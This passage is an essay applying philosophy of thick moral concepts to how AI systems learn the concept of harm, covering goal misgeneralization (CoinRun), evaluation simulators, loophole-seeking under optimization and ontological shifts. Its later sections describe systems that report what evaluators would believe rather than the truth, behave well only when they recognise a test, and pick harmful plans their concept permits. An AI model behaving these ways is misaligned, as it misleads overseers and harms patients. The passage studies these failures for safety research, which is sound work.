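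McDowell was arguing against *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes such as approval, rather than beliefs that could be true or false. Non-cognitivists such as R. M. Hare split a thick concept into a description, which settles what the concept applies to, and an attitude towards whatever fits the description. McDowell imagines an outsider observing a community with its own conception of some virtue. The outsider doesn't share the community's admiration for certain acts or even try to make sense of it. If Hare is right, the outsider should still be able to learn the description and predict which new acts the community will admire. McDowell doubts that this is always possible.

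Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument with four premises.

1. Some moral concepts really classify things, so people can apply them correctly or incorrectly.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, a concept that classifies things must pick out a natural feature of the world, one that exists whatever anyone values.
3. If a concept picks out such a feature, an outsider could in principle learn what it applies to.
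4. For at least one moral concept that classifies things, no outsider could learn this.

It follows that non-cognitivism is false. Readers interested only in whether an outsider could learn about harm can set that conclusion aside and focus on premises 3 and 4.

McDowell doubts that the outsider would succeed. His reasoning starts from *supervenience*, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. This principle does not require acts that are morally alike to share a non-moral feature. An evaluative concept could therefore be *shapeless*, meaning that no non-evaluative similarity unites the cases it covers. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) stresses that adding a word to our vocabulary would not help, because the cases would have no common non-evaluative feature for the word to name.

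Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two examples that philosophers use to make this plausible. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while giving someone a painful spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, though, sharing might be kinder. An outsider who had learned that withholding sweets is cruel would keep finding exceptions, and the earlier ones might not help him predict the next.

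These examples make shapelessness plausible but do not prove it. McDowell argues only that supervenience allows for it. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and Roberts accepts that neither side has a decisive argument.

### Is harm a thick concept?

Joseph Raz thinks that harm is evaluative by definition. In a passage Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Raz holds that saying someone caused harm means saying that the act was prima facie wrong, that is, wrong unless something outweighs it. He adds that the concept gets its specific meaning from the moral theory that contains it. If so, people with different moral theories could have different concepts of harm even if they agreed about every familiar injury.

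Philosophers' definitions of harm mostly leave out wrongness. A heart attack harms a man without wronging him, and a cat that scratches its owner harms him without doing anything immoral. But harm is still partly evaluative under most of these definitions, because they refer to welfare, which is how good a life is for the person living it.

Rule B only compares two levels of welfare, so any difficulty the outsider has must lie in working out those levels. If welfare is just pleasure and the absence of pain, he may be able to work them out from a description, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "painful" as plausibly a descriptive term. If welfare also includes friendship and self-respect, he has to recognize betrayal and humiliation, which may take as many forms as cruelty does. Choosing a baseline can also involve values, as with the default utility for the waiter's tip.

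Harm therefore seems to be a fairly simple comparison applied to a quantity that is probably evaluative. Whether this makes harm a thick concept matters less than one might expect because, as Roberts points out, McDowell never distinguishes thick concepts from thin ones, and his remarks concern evaluative concepts in general.

Analysing harm into an evaluative part and a descriptive part might not help the outsider. Roberts discusses an analysis, based on work by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, on which an act is tactful if it is good because of properties of a certain general kind, such as those involving concern for other people's feelings. The meaning of "tactful" doesn't specify which properties of this kind make an act good. Similarly, "harm" might mean a loss in whichever parts of a person's life are good for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains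 why such analyses can survive McDowell's argument. If the evaluative part helps determine what the concept applies to, someone who ignores that part may misapply the concept even though the two parts are distinct.

According to the analysis of tact, tactful acts share a descriptive pattern, although it is not part of the word's meaning. Roberts concludes that an outsider would be very unlikely to find this pattern, whereas with a shapeless concept there would be none to find. The difference hardly matters to an anthropologist with a limited set of observations, but it could matter a great deal to a learner with millions of examples, which might find a pattern if one exists.

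### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Some non-cognitivists avoid McDowell's conclusion, but not in a way that shows how an outsider could learn the concept. According to Blomberg, A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson deny that moral concepts classify things. Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn accept that they do, but deny that classifying requires a natural feature shared by all the cases. Blackburn thinks it is enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a relevant difference between them.

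Blackburn agrees that an outsider could not learn some concepts, such as "funny" and "gross". But he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a descriptive shape, and that we should expect most moral concepts to have one because it makes them easier to teach. Children learn early that hitting and biting hurt people, so his argument gives some reason to expect a shape in the central cases of harm, but less reason to expect one in the cases that divide philosophers.

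Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness, the main support for the claim that an outsider would fail. As López de Sa (2008) reports in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, they argue that people learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new acts. Finite creatures could not have learned to do this if right acts had nothing in common, or only a pattern that nobody could detect. A defender of shapelessness can then only say that people can detect the pattern but nobody can describe it in non-moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that this just revives G. E. Moore's doctrine that moral properties are a basic kind of their own.

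*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reissue of a chapter from 2000, illustrates how descriptive information guides moral judgement. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. When she learns that many more lives were lost as a result, she judges it wrong again. Each new descriptive fact changes her verdict. But she already cares about promises and lives, so the example doesn't show that a person who cared about neither could learn to change their verdicts in the same way.

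In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) argues that people can learn a concept without finding a feature that all its cases share. He cites Eleanor Rosch's work on *prototypes*, the typical members of a category. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they learn the properties of typical birds. He also cites John Horty's work on *defaults*, or rules with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

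Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that the shared feature may be a disjunction. If some games have one property and the rest have another, then all games share the feature of having one or the other. Tsu answers that such a feature can be trivial. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that are both called jade, and they share the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but this doesn't explain why they belong together. He also agrees with Jay Garfield that a pattern people can learn would have to be short and clear, and that hardly anyone has produced one even for games.

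Prototypes and defaults are evidence against a single feature common to all harms, but they don't clearly support McDowell's pessimism about whether someone who doesn't share human concerns could learn the concept. He too could learn that broken bones are typical harms and that cutting someone open is harmful by default, with an exception for surgery. This would help him less with untypical cases, such as a slowed decline or a death that was coming anyway, and these are the cases on which definitions of harm conflict.

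Väyrynen questions whether the outsider's failure would show anything special about values. It may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet he doesn't regard "painful" as evaluative. He makes the same point about biologists' concepts of anatomical structures. The difficulty of defining cruelty without mentioning cruelty would then show at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something else, which may be true of many ordinary concepts.

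Väyrynen also thinks that context removes much of the apparent variety. What counts as selfish differs from one situation to another, but once a context fixes how much priority for oneself is too much, all the selfish acts in that context exceed the same threshold. An outsider could understand that threshold without thinking of it as a threshold for selfishness. Similarly, if someone fixed the baseline for harm, which parts of welfare count, and how much weight each part gets, an outsider would have a decent chance of classifying new cases. But the outsider would need to know what each context fixes, and Väyrynen leaves open how contexts fix it.

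### The reactions of suitable judges

Cases with little in common may still be alike in how people react to them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call the view that moral concepts have only this kind of unity *restricted particularism*. López de Sa develops it with the idea of *response-dependence*, which philosophers have applied to colours and to what is funny. A response-dependent account has the form

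*x* is *F* if and only if *x* is disposed to produce response *R* in subjects *S* under conditions *C*.

The account has to specify the subjects, the response and the conditions independently, because it would be empty if it defined the subjects as whoever reacts correctly. In David Lewis's version, something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under appropriately reflective conditions, where valuing something means desiring to desire it. A similar account of harm might hold that an event harms a woman if and only if well-informed people who cared about her would, on reflection, want it not to have happened to her.

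Such accounts differ in which people they treat as the judges. Suppose human beings had evolved to be indifferent to loneliness. A *rigid* account refers to people as they actually are, so a lonely life might still have been harmful. A *flexible* account refers to people as they would have been, so it might not. López de Sa understands restricted particularism as a flexible account. On a flexible account, a learner would have to keep track of the judges as well as the acts, because the same act could be harmful in relation to one population and harmless in relation to another.

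Jackson, Pettit and Smith object to the view that only people's reactions unite the acts in a moral category, because moral arguments appeal to similarities between the acts themselves. Their example, as Tsu reports, is that people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide. López de Sa accepts that such challenges are legitimate but denies that they refute the view. He argues that people who discuss values presuppose that they are disposed to value the same things. Given that presupposition, it makes sense to ask why someone reacts differently to two similar acts, even if only reactions unite the wider category.

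Tsu uses a similar idea to explain how people can master a shapeless concept. A Chinese observer might recognize filial piety when an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice what they have in common without understanding why they count as piety. According to Tsu, the foreigner lacks the perspective from which local people see the acts as belonging together. Learning that perspective differs from finding a feature of the dances, and it does not require becoming devoted to one's parents.

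### Predicting a reaction and having it

Hare thought prediction was enough. Blomberg quotes his example of a hard-bitten person who recognizes the qualities others call kind but does not value them. If he meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that others will call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what he needs to prove, namely that the qualities are purely descriptive and that an outsider can tell which new cases are similar in the relevant way.

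Hare also misunderstood his opponents, since neither McDowell nor Williams thinks that an observer must share a community's values to follow its use of a word. Williams requires only that the observer grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination. An atheist can learn what believers find blasphemous by imagining what it would be like to hold something sacred. Blomberg complains that it isn't clear how grasping the point differs from accepting it. The atheist seems to grasp it without accepting it, but the example leaves unclear what grasping it involves.

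Someone who only extrapolates from descriptions can predict well for a long time and then go wrong when the usual signs of a reaction and its cause no longer occur together. An outsider who learns to recognize humiliation from people laughing at someone may think that a comedian is being humiliated, and miss the humiliation of a senior colleague whom everyone politely stops consulting. A person who understands why humiliation matters to people is more likely to judge both cases correctly.

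A predictor can also be wrong about harm even when it predicts people's verdicts correctly. Väyrynen notes that members of a community can be mistaken about what their own concepts apply to. Well into the twentieth century, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they believed that newborns felt little pain. A predictor that matched those doctors' verdicts would have been wrong about whether the operations hurt the babies. On a response-dependent account, the predictor should instead predict how people would react if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Recorded verdicts are only partial evidence of that, and people may not have formed a settled reaction to a new kind of case.

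Having emotional reactions to harm doesn't guarantee that a person will identify it correctly. A squeamish man may recoil from a life-saving operation and feel nothing about a fraud that ruins a stranger. An observer unmoved by suffering could in principle judge every case of harm correctly, though his indifference might affect how he acts on those judgments.

Blomberg reports Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that connectionist models, an early name for neural networks, show that a physical system could master a shapeless concept. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to test whether structured moral representations can emerge from language alone, without a body or direct social interaction. It reports that the models organize moral concepts internally in a way that corresponds to human judgement. This is some evidence that a learner can acquire much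 of the structure of moral concepts without living a human life. But the text a model learns from is full of people's complaints, excuses and reasons, so it has much more to go on than McDowell's outsider, who makes no attempt to understand why people care. Its success therefore does not show that it could have learned the same structure from descriptions of the acts alone.

### Mistaken about harm, or talking about something else

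Suppose a system agrees with people about every familiar case, then says that the doctor who slowed her patient's decline harmed him. The system could be mistaken about harm, or it could be applying a different concept correctly. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, from the early 1990s, helps to distinguish these possibilities.

Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment adapts Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam concluded that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to their liquid, so if they say that water isn't H₂O, they are not contradicting us. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticize one another. In the story, though, our use of these words tracks the consequences of acts,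 while theirs tracks conformity to certain duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. If moral words worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things. Horgan and Timmons think it more natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is right.

In a similar case for harm, people on Twin Earth follow Rule A and we follow Rule B, but both forbid harm, apologize for it and compensate its victims. When they call the doctor's treatment harmful, they seem to disagree with us about whether she owes her patient an apology. If they used "harm" only to record any drop in welfare, and applying the word had no consequences for anyone, we would probably translate it as "decline" and see no disagreement.

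On this view, people whose concepts of harm are structured differently can still disagree about the same question, roughly what deserves to be treated as harm. Väyrynen similarly allows that two thinkers can grasp the same meaning and disagree about what it applies to. Whether the system is mistaken would then depend partly on the role its concept plays. If it uses "harm" to decide what to avoid and justify, its verdict on the doctor conflicts with ours. If it uses the word only to report what people would call harmful, the system is wrong by its own standard. If the word is an internal label for declining welfare, the system has a different concept and may be applying it correctly.

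On a flexible response-dependent account, "we" in Lewis's formula means the speaker and those with similar dispositions. The two peoples could then each be right about what they value, and their apparent disagreement would rest on a false presupposition that they are alike. Janice Dowell doubts that such thought experiments settle anything about meaning, because our intuitions are reliable at most for languages we speak, and nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Her objection is a reason not to rely much on the verdict about translation. The dispute over whether the doctor should apologize would remain whatever we decided about the word.

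### Evidence for and against shapelessness

A learner given only non-evaluative descriptions of events, each labelled as harmful or not, would come close to McDowell's outsider. Shapelessness would be less plausible if this learner, trained on harms such as physical injuries and thefts, correctly recognised harms that had little in common with them, such as betrayals and humiliations. It would be more plausible if the learner kept failing on such cases however many examples it received, but succeeded once it also learned why people minded the earlier harms.

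Neither result would be conclusive. A learner could pass any finite test and still be following a rule that goes wrong later, as in Kripke's puzzle, and failure might only mean that the pattern was too complicated for that learner. The descriptions would also have to be worded carefully, because words such as "tease" and "betray" are already partly evaluative. To show that values were responsible for a failure, an experimenter would have to compare harm with equally complicated non-evaluative concepts. If the learner did just as badly with "game" or "painful", Väyrynen's explanation would be the better one.

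Testing the parts of the concept of harm separately would also help. Suppose a learner judges cases correctly when given the welfare levels and the baseline, but fails when it has to work them out from a description. That learner can compare welfare levels with a baseline but has trouble recognizing what is good or bad for people, and more examples of the comparison would not fix this.

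## Goal misgeneralization and the pursuit of the wrong concept

A system that chooses actions, rather than only classifying events for someone else to act on, applies its concept of harm to its own options. A difference in that concept can therefore change what the system pursues. But two systems can disagree about whether an option is harmful and still make the same choice if both rank the same option highest.

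Suppose a hospital's AI system decides whether to give each patient a drug or to wait. Its developers want it to maximize the patient's final welfare minus a penalty of 100 if the drug harms her under Rule B, which compares her with how she would have been without the drug. The system might instead learn the same goal with Rule A, which compares her with how she was before the drug. Waiting carries no penalty under either goal.

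| Patient | Waiting, either goal | Drug, Rule B goal | Drug, Rule A goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable at 50; the drug raises her to 70 (in training) | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Stable at 50; the drug lowers her to 30 (in training) | 50 | −70 | −70 |
| Declining from 50 to 20; the drug slows this, leaving her at 35 (new) | 20 | 35 | −65 |
| Recovering from 30 to 70; the drug keeps her at 30 (new) | 70 | −70 | 30 |

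The system makes the same choices for stable patients under either goal. Under the Rule A goal, it withholds a drug that would help the declining patient. The rules also give different answers about whether the drug harms the recovering patient, but the system waits under either goal because she does better without the drug.

### Two goals that reward the same acts

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues give definitions that fit this example. They express a goal as a utility function and call a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

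- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. The hospital is ambiguous between the two goals as long as all its patients are stable.
- *Substantially divergent utility*: another goal diverges substantially from the training goal if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other goal is very suboptimal for the training goal. On a ward of declining patients, every optimal policy for the Rule A goal leaves them at 20 when 35 was possible. The definition sets no threshold for "very suboptimal", but a loss of 15 points per patient seems large enough.
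- *Goal misgeneralization*: an agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training goal under every training distribution but, under new distributions, is optimal for some other goal and very suboptimal for the training goal.

Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a training strategy that may return any agent that is optimal under the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, the strategy may return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the training goal during training, so the strategy may return it. It then performs very badly on the training goal wherever the two goals diverge. Theorem 4 of Richens and colleagues shows that certain objectives are flawed however faithfully a system pursues them,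 whereas under Lemma 1 a system can pursue the wrong objective even when the developers' objective is right.

The lemma shows what a training strategy may produce, but not how likely that outcome is. It assumes that the strategy is *indifferent* among capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it may return any of them. This already allows for the misgeneralizing agent, so the lemma mostly makes explicit what ambiguity implies. The inductive biases of a real training method might strongly favour one of the two rules, and a strategy that examined an agent's internals might distinguish the two kinds of agent. The lemma also requires exact ambiguity, and the two goals would no longer have the same optimal policies if even one training distribution included declining patients.

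### What evaluators would call harmful

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in how to train a system to report what it believes about facts its developers cannot observe. They call a system an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator believes to be true. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A system trained on these labels could learn to report either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. The two answers differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

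A system trained to identify harm might instead learn to predict what evaluators would call harmful. Suppose clinicians label treatments after reading patients' charts, and a new drug slowly damages the kidneys without affecting anything on the chart. A system that knows about the damage will call the drug harmful if it reports its own belief, but harmless if it predicts the clinicians' label, because they can't see the damage.

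Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such systems, under some technical conditions. First, if evaluators make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system optimal for the training goal is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because an honest answer may still be the system's best option. Second, if evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an indifferent training strategy may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

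A correct label for the declining patient counts against Rule A. Developers would find this rival harder to rule out, because its answers match the clinicians' labels by definition, so no label they give can count against it. Even on a response-dependent account of harm, the system would be predicting the wrong people's judgments, because the clinicians have seen only a chart.

The results assume that developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The question "Will this drug harm her?" does this only after someone has settled what "harm" means.

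### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun using *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

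It isn't always obvious whether an agent is pursuing a goal, since an observer can invent a goal that rewards almost any behaviour. Langosco and colleagues therefore use an agent's movements to compare the hypothesis that it is pursuing one of a set of possible goals with the hypothesis that it is just following some policy without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had a goal when it reliably went to the target's old location. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

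An agent's score can make its goal seem closer to the intended one than it is. In another experiment with the game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the difference may only be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can run into a coin on its way to somewhere else. In the same way, a system with the Rule A goal could avoid most of the harms that Rule B counts.

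In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then separated colour from shape by offering it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards did not favour colour or shape, so either choice could be a mistake only relative to what the designers intended.

Two parts of the CoinRun agent also learned different things. The critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor, which chose the moves, went straight through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The critic is far simpler than a concept of harm, but the result shows that a trained system can pursue something other than what it evaluates highly.

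### Predicting which goal a system will pursue

Developers usually train large AI models in several stages, so a later goal may conflict with an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that searched mazes for coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that the agents had never seen.

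The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents continued to value features of their first target after training on the second, even if the second target lacked them. If the targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about what was new in the second target. In those cases, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

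Something similar could happen with harm. Suppose a model first learns to avoid making people worse off than they were, and later training rewards it according to Rule B. Most harms in the later examples also leave people worse off than before, so the model may already do well and learn little about comparing outcomes with what would otherwise have happened. This is only an analogy, because Brown and Young used one network design in one type of maze and trained each agent only once.

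They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how much the agent comes to value each feature. They fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, but it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than any of the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

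Bellot and colleagues ask when an observer who sees only a system's behaviour can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in a new environment. They assume that the system chooses what it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if the new conditions were common in training, or if she has watched the system in several environments. If a medical system learns that something about its patients will change, but not how, she cannot rule out any decision.

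A system with its own concept of success is even harder to predict. In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI pursues its own notion of a patient's health instead of the biomarker its developers measure. If an observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour does not constrain which treatment she should expect it to prefer. If she knows that whenever the biomarker indicates health, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's own notion does too, she can show that the AI's expected advantage for one treatment over the other is at least −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound would be −0.4 if the AI pursued the biomarker. She would need a bound above zero to rule out the other treatment, so she still can't predict the choice even when the two concepts closely match.

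### Understanding harm and wanting to avoid it

Large language models can explain many human concepts, including harm, but more capable systems could still pursue the wrong one. Nate Soares makes this argument about happiness in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He expects powerful systems to understand what people mean by happiness, and notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people with opiates should not count. The difficulty is getting a system to pursue that concept. Developers could reward a system for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by "happy", and the goal it learned from the rewards could still differ greatly from its explicit understanding.

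In the same way, a medical system might explain Rule B perfectly and apply it whenever someone asks whether a treatment is harmful, but use Rule A to choose treatments. Testing its answers would then reveal little about its goal.

Soares also distinguishes two ways a system that seemed to promote happiness in training could fail later. It might pursue a concept of happiness that matches ours only in ordinary cases, and eventually lock people in cells and drug them. Or it might never have pursued happiness, and instead have a mixture of other drives, such as desires for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour in training. Correcting the concept would help only in the first case. He compares the second case with human evolution. Natural selection favoured the ancestors of people who now use contraception, but those ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to misapply.

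Several readers questioned this distinction in the comments on Soares's essay. One argued that a single wrong concept and a mixture of drives differ only in degree, since the system has the wrong goal in both cases, and what counts as a single goal depends on how one describes it. That seems right as a point about classification, but the distinction still matters to a developer deciding what to correct. Another reader, from the team behind the CoinRun experiments, preferred to call the wrong concept of happiness a misspecified reward. If the reward counts drugged people as happy, a system that drugs people does well by its training objective. Likewise, if the people labelling cases of harm use Rule A, a system that learns Rule A has learned what they taught it.

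Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, is more optimistic that understanding a concept can lead a system to be motivated by it. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect current methods to produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith points out that language models learn concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from pretraining on human writing, before developers train them to behave in particular ways. He accepts that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but argues that having the concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Evolution could not have shaped human motives through the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because people acquired that concept only recently.

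Carlsmith adds that fairly simple training has produced behaviour that often carries over well to new situations. Anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easier. Most of the misbehaviour he discusses served goals that people can recognize, such as completing a task. But he concedes that researchers who look inside models may notice human-like concepts more readily than alien ones, and he still thinks it quite plausible that these systems' motives will turn out to be strange.

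Soares's argument is a reason to doubt that a model that learns a concept early will be motivated by it. Brown and Young's results do not resolve this doubt, because rewards had already trained their agents to pursue their first targets, whereas reading about harm may not motivate a model to avoid it. Carlsmith's argument, like appeals to naturalness and simplicity, counts against a concept as odd as quarm but gives little reason to expect Rule B over Rule A, since both are human concepts. A model could also learn the concept "harm that someone would notice", which is human too.

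### Optimization and the gaps in a concept

Even if two concepts of harm disagree on very few of a system's options, the system can still choose those options often. Suppose the hospital's system uses Rule A and has to increase income from occupied beds without harming patients. Of the 1,000 plans it considers, 990 are ordinary and raise income by at most 5%. The other 10 raise it by at least 20% but are bad for patients. Eight of these make patients sicker than they were, so Rule A forbids them. The other two delay recoveries, which Rule A permits because nobody ends up worse off than before.

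If the system picked a plan at random, it would have a 0.2% chance of choosing one that delays recoveries, but if it picks the most profitable plan that Rule A allows, it is certain to choose one. This doesn't require a search for flaws in Rule A or any intent to hurt people. Rule A removes most of the profitable ways to exploit patients, and the ones it fails to count as harmful are the most profitable plans left.

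This effect is strongest when a concept is too permissive in cases where harm is profitable. A more thorough search for income is more likely to find a profitable harm that Rule A wrongly permits. If Rule A instead wrongly forbids a treatment, the search turns up other plans, though patients may lose a benefit. If the cases of disagreement were unrelated to income, the search would not tend to favour them. Soares makes the related point that a concept can match ours while a system is weak and fail once the system is powerful enough to bring about extreme situations.

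Carlsmith discusses the same problem under the name *nearest unblocked neighbor*. A system that pursues some outcome while trying to avoid lying may look for a route that does not quite count as lying, which tests the boundaries of the category. He accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would lead to a future with almost nothing that people value. He therefore thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, and avoid giving them long-term goals of their own where possible. Refusals can rest on an imperfect concept as long as they work in the dangerous situations the system actually meets, and developers can limit those situations by restricting what the system can do.

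Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though specially constructed images can fool them. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary cases, but people usually find those images by searching for them, and a system that searches for profitable plans may similarly find the gaps in its own concept of harm. His proposal therefore depends heavily on how many harmful options the system still has and how much it gains from them.

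### Broader training data

Developers can also add training cases on which the rival goals disagree. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeats the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then generalized to coins anywhere in the level. This suggests that training does not have to include every kind of disagreement. But variety in general was not enough, since the original levels already differed greatly in layout, with the coin always at the end.

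*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines how common cases that separate a proxy goal from the true goal must be for training to rule out the proxy. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that does as well as possible by the proxy goal can do badly by the true one. Standard training aims for a high average score, but in practice the policy it finds only comes close to the best average. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 0.1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy can then lose at most 0.001 on average, and training may not correct so small a loss. The paper's first theorem is that this failure is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

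The paper's alternative uses optimization to find the disagreements during training. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the difference between the best possible score and the policy's score. A program called the adversary searches for training levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. If the agent pursues the wrong goal, distinguishing levels have high regret and the adversary selects more of them. By the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small amount of the minimum, its average score in deployment is within the same amount of the best possible. This holds for any mix of levels the adversary can select, provided the agent can observe the whole level.

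Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three types of maze. Agents had to find cheese that was usually in a corner in the first type and usually on a dish in the second. In the third, they had to collect keys to open chests, and a misgeneralizing agent would collect more keys than it needed. Standard training failed in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, but in the dish maze 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

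That method used an algorithm to calculate the best possible score on each level, which developers can rarely do. In the key maze, it did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts. No method could select distinguishing levels where none existed, but a variant that could create them by editing other levels succeeded.

Applying this to harm would be much harder. An adversary could search for patients on whom a medical system does badly, but it would need a measure of how well the system could have done by the right concept of harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. People can probably agree on the right label for the slowed decline. They are less likely to agree about the golf clubs or the heart attack that came just before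 the cannonball, and a confident label in those cases would only teach the system the labeller's view.

Broader data also have to resemble situations the system will face, because a capable model might recognize an elaborate moral dilemma as a test and learn to behave well only in tests. If Brown and Young's results carry over to larger models, developers may do better to include cases where the concepts conflict early, before the system has learned to rely on a feature the concepts share.

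Developers who add cases to penalize an evaluation simulator would need labels based on information the original evaluators lacked. For example, they could relabel the kidney drug after tests a year later revealed the damage. A system that had learned to predict the clinicians' first impressions would then lose reward. But a system that predicted what clinicians would say after a year of tests would keep its reward, and it could still misjudge a drug whose damage takes ten years to appear.

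## Ontological shifts in the categories behind harm

Labels for new cases help only if the people who write them and the system that learns from them divide the world into the same categories. Friedl and colleagues assume this, since every question in their framework names a variable in one shared causal model. But both systems and people can change their basic categories as they learn. Such a change is called an *ontological shift*, where an *ontology* is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world.

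An ontological shift changes how a system describes every case, including familiar ones. The slowed decline was only an unusual case, new to a system that had learned from scratches and lunches but still described by the same three levels of welfare. Suppose a hospital's system starts with variables for patients, illnesses and treatments, and later replaces them with a more accurate model of cells and molecules. A scratch is now a pattern of torn membranes and nerve signals, and nothing in the new model is labelled "patient" or "welfare". A goal that mentions patients' welfare has no clear meaning in this model until someone connects the two descriptions.

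*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) uses the simple example of Pluto to show how the boundaries of people's concepts move. Astronomers revised the category "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed. Categories can also merge, as when Greek astronomers realized that the morning star and the evening star were one object.

A changed category can be hard to tell from changed circumstances. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), developers can in principle correct an ordinary distribution shift by retraining on new data, but "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once AI-generated misinformation is common. One could equally say that the concept is the same and being helpful now takes more checking. The distinction still matters for prevention, because developers can look for unusual cases by comparing new inputs with the training data,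 but this comparison won't reveal a change in a system's categories if its inputs stay ordinary.

### A corridor with an extra place

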